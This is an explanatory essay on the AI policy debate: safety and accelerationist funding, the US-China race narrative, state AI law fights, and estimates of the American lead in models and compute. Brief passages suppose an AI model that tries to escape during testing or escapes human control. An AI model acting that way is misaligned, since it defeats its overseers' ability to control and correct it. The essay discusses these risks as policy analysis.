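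The best evidence that China is a pretext is that the administration warns about China but also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to it. Hyams thinks officials who really feared China would not sell it the chips. An official could answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The policy may also just be inconsistent. Amodei invokes China too but doesn't want AI development to go faster, so at least some of the fear is sincere.

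Some critics also accuse accelerationists of not caring whether humanity survives. Musk has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting people ahead of digital minds. That is a rival's account of a private conversation and weak evidence of what accelerationists in general believe. Andreessen, for example, does care whether humanity survives, but he thinks AI won't cause extinction.

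He also thinks his opponents are the ones who are careless with lives. He writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". If advanced AI would cure diseases and make poor countries rich, a year's delay would have victims, though nobody could identify them.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone like Hubinger, who puts that chance above 10%,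 could easily believe that a year of safety research would do so. LeCun puts the entire risk below 0.01%, so by his estimate even removing it completely would save fewer than 800,000 lives in expectation, and a delay that led to more deaths than that would be a mistake. Each of them can think the other's policy would kill people without either being indifferent to human life.

### The money on each side

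Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Ben Smith, but only part of that goes to AI safety because it also funds other causes, including global health and farm animals. This funding may grow quickly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, though nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

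The commercial stakes are larger. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, by O'Sullivan's account, which is nearly twice the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to every cause since 2011. An investment gives the investor a reason to care about regulation, though it is not a political donation.

Political spending is easier to compare, because AI's supporters and critics both ran networks of super PACs in the 2026 midterms. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put their spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Sledge found that $50.7 million of the two main networks' money went to the primaries, much of it to a single New York race over a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law.

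| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's New York primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

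Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. In the New York race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other and still lost, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then did badly in November. It spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive race, and the candidate lost. The larger figure of $250 million that also circulates comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and includes money from the cryptocurrency industry, which probably supplied most of it.

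Companies influence politics through direct lobbying and personal access as well as election spending. A safety charity with a large grant cannot easily match that access. In September, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an onstage interview and told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax.

### What a motive shows

A speaker's motives matter when the speaker is asking to be believed, because a statement is better evidence when the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disinterested researcher would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who first thought the danger 10% likely should think it about 47% likely after hearing the warning. An executive who profits from alarm might give the same warning 80% of the time if the danger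 were real and 60% of the time if it were not. That warning should raise the listener's estimate only from 10% to about 13%.

A listener can check an argument without trusting the speaker. Yudkowsky's funding doesn't affect whether training lets developers choose an AI system's goals, and the investments of Andreessen's firm don't affect whether a slowdown would give China the lead. Andreessen accepted this in his 2023 essay, writing that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", though he then impugned several actors' motives. Adelstein made the same point for the other side when he told Roytburg that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious is not an argument against it.

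If people's motives are a reason to discount their arguments, that has to apply to both sides. Andreessen has given $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI rules, and Huang sells AI chips. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails, and Amodei runs a company whose reputation rests on taking danger seriously. Some motives aren't financial. Pinker has been publicly skeptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Yudkowsky has spent most of his life warning about it, so it would be embarrassing for either to change his mind.

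Motives deserve most attention when outsiders cannot check a claim. If a company announces that an unreleased model tried to escape during testing, or that its new model is perfectly safe, the public has little evidence beyond the company's word. The sensible response is to let independent auditors examine the model.

Funding can also distort a debate even when everyone in it is honest. O'Sullivan argues that philanthropic money has drawn young researchers toward superintelligence and away from present harms. Companies that pay for research similarly influence which questions researchers ask. Having many papers or experts on one side is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although each paper still needs an answer on its merits.

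### People who reject both camps

Some critics think the two sides have too much in common. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) attributes both the panic over rogue machines and the utopian hype about AI to the same misleading metaphors. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all the main camps, including AI ethics, treat the technology's course as more or less fixed. That criticism fits Andreessen better than Yudkowsky's institute, which would be unlikely to campaign for an international ban if it thought superintelligence was inevitable.

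The most developed alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as something like a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. It argues that many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology to keep people safe. It places defenders of existing institutions in the group that takes only the bottlenecks seriously. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously, and the three researchers have founded a nonprofit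 to work in it.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An executive may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic may reply that clinical trials take years no matter how fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next how to make the trials faster. Their point about trials also weakens Andreessen's argument about deaths from delay. If trials limit how soon cures arrive, delaying AI by a year would delay cures by less than a year, and faster trials might save more lives than faster AI.

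They accept that slowing down can give society valuable time, but they want to spend more effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harms from AI. Someone with Christiano's fears would object that bottlenecks such as drug approval only restrain those who wait for permission, which an AI system that had escaped human control would not do. How much this objection matters depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research without human help, which Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as the models improve.

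## How did the idea of an unstoppable AI race take hold?

The idea that nobody can stop AI comes partly from an old belief that technology follows its own course whatever people want. It also comes from the race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. This narrative dates mainly from 2017. Since then people have used it to argue for restricting chip exports, for selling chips abroad, and against nearly every kind of regulation.

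### Does technology follow its own course?

Scholars call the older belief technological determinism. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), argued that the steam mill came after the hand mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. They also rarely get far beyond it, because they need existing knowledge and industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful one until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Heilbroner applied his sequence only to societies that wanted to develop such machines, and he favored no more than a "soft determinism" about the effects of machines on society.

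The recent history of AI gives him some support. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. The company said little about its methods, yet DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. But Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI's release had already settled the main question, which was whether the approach worked. Because DeepSeek was following OpenAI, the episode is better evidence that discoveries spread fast than that they are inevitable.

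In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more careful version, the "technological completion conjecture". He conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He thought this could be false if a physically possible technology were too difficult to build however long people tried, or if people never got around to building one they could have built. Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves open when capabilities will arrive, in what order, and whether anyone will use them.

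Historians of technology mostly reject determinism. Their standard objection is that technology has "human causes", without which it would have no history (American Historical Association, 2014). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an essay by Sam Altman, which describes how people learned to "melt sand", add some impurities and end up with AI. A reader could easily forget that the process involved a long series of expensive bets. The criticism is mostly fair, but Altman also wrote that the path ahead is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and human will is the sort of cause historians have in mind.

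Human causes can still be very hard to resist. If armies that refuse a useful weapon tend to lose to armies that adopt it, the weapon will spread even though every general was free to refuse. This kind of determinism requires a rival, but it doesn't require machines to have a course of their own. In the American debate about AI, the rival is China.

### From China's plan to "Situational Awareness"

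In July 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

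In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people remembered the first part. Russia never came close to leading in AI, so his remark mattered mainly as a slogan for others. Nine years later Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

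The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly, from fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 to more than 50,000 by 2018, according to the researchers Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a real race and mere talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they granted that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's new goals and the competition between companies for a small pool of talented researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since become more skeptical, and now calls the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, a "dangerous fiction".

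Their warning had little visible effect, partly because American companies found the race useful. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included an answer to calls to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

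AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces this argument through debates about antitrust, privacy and public funding. In 2021, for example, a lobby group for the large technology companies claimed that four antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar claim, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the industry. Meanwhile, China's government was enforcing its own antitrust laws more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent and adding data protection rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where a witness warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of regulation could therefore cite China either as an unregulated rival or as an example of overregulation.

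The industry had help spreading the narrative. In 2021 a congressional commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. President Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. After ChatGPT's release that November, some administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Transformer names two research organizations, CSET and RAND, among the influences on their thinking. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which David Sacks accuses of funding the doomers and which is also Transformer's main funder. Some of the people who most feared an AI catastrophe therefore helped convince US officials that the country was in a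 race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most widely read version of the argument in June 2024. His essay series "Situational Awareness" predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI, and declared that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants. He also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and hoped the United States would have a large enough lead to give up some of it to work on safety, much as Amodei later proposed.

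Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. By the spring of 2026 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had called for something close to this, as had others. In August 2024 Werner (2024), one of the critics, had warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that "us-versus-them" language wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join the race.

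### DeepSeek, Paris and the action plan

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri puts R1's training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, but adds that the full cost of development was probably much higher. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

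Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said R1 showed that the president had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, so the model's success cannot have been his reason. Its success is also weak evidence of whether the order had slowed anyone down. Arbel and Tokson describe the order's requirements for companies as basic safety reporting.

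Beijing also made use of DeepSeek's model. The Columbia researcher Mariel Povolny wrote in *Discourse About the AI Race Is Devolving Into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that the Communist Party wanted a symbol of Chinese prowess, while the Trump administration wanted to justify a wartime economy for AI. Graylin wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government had known much about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand. If so, people on both sides presented a private company's largely independent work as a milestone in a national race.

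Three weeks later Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and he warned European governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. This was a change of direction from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, which had been about safety, although Abiri notes that its declaration bound the countries only to meet again. China signed the closing statement in Paris, which wasn't binding either, but the United States and Britain declined to.

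The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it compared this with the space race. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out federal money.

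By then the Trump administration had changed what winning meant. Biden's officials had worried about China reaching AGI first, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Sacks said that America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Selling Nvidia's chips to China is a serious mistake if the goal is to reach AGI first, but it may be the way to win if the goal is market share. Officials still described AI as a race after this reversal, which suggests that the idea had never done much to determine the policy.

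The industry's requests changed in a similar way. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that companies first invoked the race mainly to fend off regulation, and that it now also serves as an argument for investment and subsidies, on the theory that the companies' success is in the national interest. OpenAI has argued that even letting AI companies train on copyrighted work is a matter of national security. Chip companies have had a harder time because the same concern about China led to export controls that closed off a large market.

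### The campaign against state AI laws

The attempt in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI is the best test of the narrative's power. There had been a similar fight in California over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. Andreessen's firm paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he gave other reasons.

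In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could weaken the economy and "undermine" national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Its supporters repeatedly cited China. One lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Supporters ran advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead".

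The House passed the bill on 22 May, but members were voting on Trump's whole economic program, so the result is little evidence of what they thought of the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed removing the moratorium so that states could keep protecting children and musicians from technology companies. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it.

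Its supporters tried again that autumn, when Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but didn't get enough support. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, the companies still wanted Congress to act. The super PAC network Leading the Future therefore made a single set of national rules one of its aims in the midterms.

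The race narrative was evidently influential enough to bring the moratorium close to passing and to keep reviving it. But when senators voted on the moratorium by itself, fear of China mattered less than concern about children, musicians and states' rights.

### "Win first, tidy up later"

Abiri calls the reasoning behind such campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the competition argument applied to safety rules, and he thinks it depends on three assumptions:

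1. A burst of speed now produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hurried and lightly supervised AI takes away.

If all three are true, governments should remove the rules now and write new ones after they have won.

Abiri rejects all of them. He answers the first by pointing to how fast Chinese models have caught up. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with the success of Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. That goes too far, since both companies had many other advantages. A review he cites in a footnote supports the more modest conclusion that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

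The second assumption also looks doubtful. Suppose a law made every company wait two weeks for outside testers before releasing a model. If a company kept developing its next model during the wait, its releases would come two weeks later than they otherwise would have, but the delay wouldn't grow with each release. Two weeks is about 15% of the 93-day lead that Raschka estimated in December, which is a real setback but wouldn't decide a race. A rule that delayed training would set companies back further, because the delays would add up.

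His answer to the third assumption builds on his answer to the first. If AI capabilities spread within months, a country that develops dangerous ones without safeguards will soon face adversaries who have them too. He says countries are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits", and he expects worse disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons that are easier to make after that, and AGI that is harder to control in the long run.

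Abiri makes his task easier by attributing to his opponents the extreme view that each extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Hegseth's order on military AI comes close to that view, but Vance complained only of "excessive" regulation, and many Democrats who talk about beating China also want guardrails. Refuting the extreme view shows that supporters of deregulation need to say how long a particular rule would delay development, which they rarely do, but it does not show that every safety rule is worth the delay.

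### How a race can make itself true

Suppose, to simplify, that each country develops AI as fast as it expects the other to. If both expect a sprint, both will sprint, and each will find that it was right about the other. Expecting a moderate pace would be just as self-fulfilling. An official who looks only at the rival's speed cannot tell whether the rival wanted to sprint or was responding to somebody else's sprint.

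International relations scholars call the general problem a security dilemma, because the steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another. Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way "hyperstition".

Both countries show signs of this. Nine months after the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips and basic software. Abiri thinks the race has also influenced Chinese regulation. In 2023 the government dropped a draft requirement that companies get a license before offering generative AI, although it kept its censorship rules and security assessments. He admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because the government makes such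 decisions in private.

The narrative can also weaken the people who might slow things down. When the American action plan came out, the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Afterward, the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

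These examples don't establish that American rhetoric has made China go faster. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the prophecy has only partly come true, and the United States could still avoid fulfilling it. But the more the prophecy has come true, the weaker this argument gets. If China is already racing, knowing that American fears prompted it would not make it safer for the United States to stop alone.

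### The rivalry came first

Defenders of the race narrative reply that it spread because it describes something real. China and the United States were competing over military and industrial technology well before China released its AI plan in July 2017. In November 2014 the American defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a program to preserve the country's military edge over China and Russia, and Pentagon planners soon made AI and autonomous machines central to it. In May 2015 China published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to lead in fields such as robotics and depend less on foreign chips. The Obama administration released a national strategy for AI research in October 2016.

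This reply is right that the rivalry is real, and serious critics of the narrative agree. Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, calls the competition real and says that export controls serve legitimate security purposes. But he disputes that AI has a finish line. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and he expects an advantage in software to end much sooner.

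A long rivalry justifies some measures proposed in its name, such as guarding AI companies' secrets against spies, but it does not by itself justify dropping safety tests. Countries have competed over cars and medicines for decades, often fiercely, and still regulate both.

An earlier dispute over supercomputers shows how hard it can be to tell a real rivalry from a self-fulfilling one. In 2015 the American government stopped Intel from supplying processors for several Chinese supercomputers because it believed China was using such machines for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, which ran on Chinese processors. China had been working on its own chips for years and might have built the machine anyway, but the ban gave it another reason to hurry.

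## Would slowing down give the lead to a rival?

The argument that slowing down would give a rival the lead rests on how short the American lead is. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months and urges Americans to settle their fears of AI and pull further ahead. A slowdown would shorten that lead, and Chinese developers show little sign of slowing down too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies moving ahead while some American ones delayed releases over security risks.

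In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Prasad and Welch argue that even a brief loss of the lead might be dangerous. They think AI is like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which falling behind at any moment was a risk, and unlike a marathon, in which it doesn't matter who is ahead halfway. If China drew level in AI but expected to fall back again, Xi Jinping might decide to attack Taiwan before the chance passed. They make an exception only if fears for human survival become "overwhelming".

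This argument is flawed because any country that expects to lose ground faces pressure to act before it is too late. One example used to support the argument is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought their dependence on it would only grow. A widening American lead could therefore put the same pressure on Xi.

A lead also gives people time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long hacking abilities take to spread from closed models to ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that this gap gives advance notice of what will soon be freely available. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, defenders would get less notice.

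### How far ahead are American models?

Most measurements compare closed American models with open-weight ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap roughly indicates the American lead over China, though it leaves out any Chinese model whose maker keeps the weights private.

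Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Under this method, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, when the gap was 93 days. The method also counts a model only once its weights are released, but Willison was already using Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, when the gap was only 52 days.

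Kimi K3, the previous version, had alarmed Silicon Valley in July. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts said it could narrow the gap to "weeks". By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out, while DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind in January 2025. The gap at release has shrunk across these three Chinese models, but three models are too few to show a clear trend.

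The estimated lag is longer for cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many hacking tests into one score. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that score to compare GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

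The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because they use different models. Epoch AI published its estimate a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. AISI later found that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. That suggests a gap of roughly five months, within the four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July.

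The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Results can differ even between two hacking tests. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known security flaws but trailed it at exploiting them.

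Whether a test's questions are public may matter more than either. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to. If Chinese developers do this more, public tests understate their lag, and Wang's estimate of six to nine months is closer to the truth than Raschka's three.

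All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached a given score earlier in private. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so counting from the public release understates its lead by about two weeks. A company that delays its releases for safety but continues its research will seem to be losing a lead that it still has. Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the American lead could be larger or smaller than measured. It is probably larger, because American companies have more computing power and have been delaying some releases over security risks.

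### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power, or compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

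Satellite photographs support the general picture. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's computing power was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

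Counting chips by location understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the compute of the Inner Mongolian site.

Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. If he is roughly right, Chinese developers are doing far better than one would expect from their chips, since they are only three to nine months behind on most measures. One likely reason is that they copy from American companies, which is directly relevant to how much of the American lead a slowdown would lose.

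Parrack argues that compute is America's real advantage and that the country might lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. As AI does more of the research, extra compute provides more AI researchers and experiments. It also lets a country put more AI to work across its economy and, if necessary, its military. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. The objection has some force, because if five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a pooled Chinese project.

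### How long would the lead last?

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured in months of progress at its normal pace. It slows to a fraction s of that pace while its rival moves at r. The gap then shrinks by r − s every month, so the lead is gone after

L / (r − s) months.

If the leader is 6 months ahead and slows to half speed while the rival continues at full speed, for example, the rival would catch up after 12 months.

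This assumes the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that partly copies the leader will slow down too, because it has less new work to copy. Suppose 60% of the rival's progress depends on the leader, so that its pace is r = 0.4 + 0.6s, where s is the leader's pace. When the leader slows to half speed, the rival's pace falls to 0.7. The gap then shrinks by only 0.2 a month, and the lead lasts 30 months.

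| Leader's pace | 3-month lead, no copying | 3-month lead, 60% copying | 6-month lead, no copying | 6-month lead, 60% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (0) | 3 months | 7.5 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Half speed (0.5) | 6 months | 15 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 80% speed (0.8) | 15 months | 37.5 months | 30 months | 75 months |

Copying at this rate makes any lead last two and a half times as long. The leader's loss depends on the total progress it gives up, so a six-month pause reduces the lead by as much as a year at half speed. Either would reduce it by six months without copying, or 2.4 months with it. A country that starts three months ahead would therefore end up three months behind without copying, but would keep a lead of about 18 days with it.

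Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress depends on American work, and 60% is only an example. The formula also underestimates the rival's pace at first, because a rival that is six months behind still has six months of the leader's past work to copy and wouldn't slow down immediately. But it overestimates the rival's pace once the rival has almost caught up, because copying alone can't take a rival past the company it is copying. If the rival's own research would carry it at only 0.4 of normal speed, it would have trouble overtaking even a leader at half speed.

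### What sets the rival's pace?

Export controls on chips are the most direct way for the United States to slow Chinese developers. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to these controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

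How much a slowdown would affect the American lead depends on how well export controls on chips are enforced. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute that the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the government allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, it would fall to about 2. Yet the agency responsible for stopping the smuggling had about $50 million a year for this work.

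Opponents say the controls push China to make its own chips and its researchers to do more with less. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington does, and that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the opponents some support by granting that scarcity pushes companies toward risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. But most of the biggest innovations have still come from companies with plenty of it, because testing ideas takes compute too.

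The controls tightened in late 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American AI companies acted together in November against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and copying from American models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that this could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) explains how China's rapid construction of power plants helps it compete, though China still needs chips to use the electricity.

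Stricter controls would reduce how much of their lead American companies lose by slowing down. If the controls held Chinese developers to 80% of their normal pace, American companies could slow to 80% of theirs without losing any of that lead.

Much of the dispute over copying concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, while people have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with only about 4 billion. He guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company match a stronger model with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters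 that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 33.8%.

Sequoia Capital, which invests in technology companies, says distillation explains only part of China's lead in open-weight models, but shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong model to a nearly leading one. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop it if a government backs it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives skill as the first explanation. Z.ai has been developing the GLM line since 2021, longer than almost any other company in the industry has worked on its own models. An American slowdown would have different effects under the two explanations, because Z.ai would keep its experience even if Claude stopped improving.

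Distillation also gives American companies a reason to keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers. That would stop Chinese companies from training on those models' outputs, without requiring any slowdown in research.

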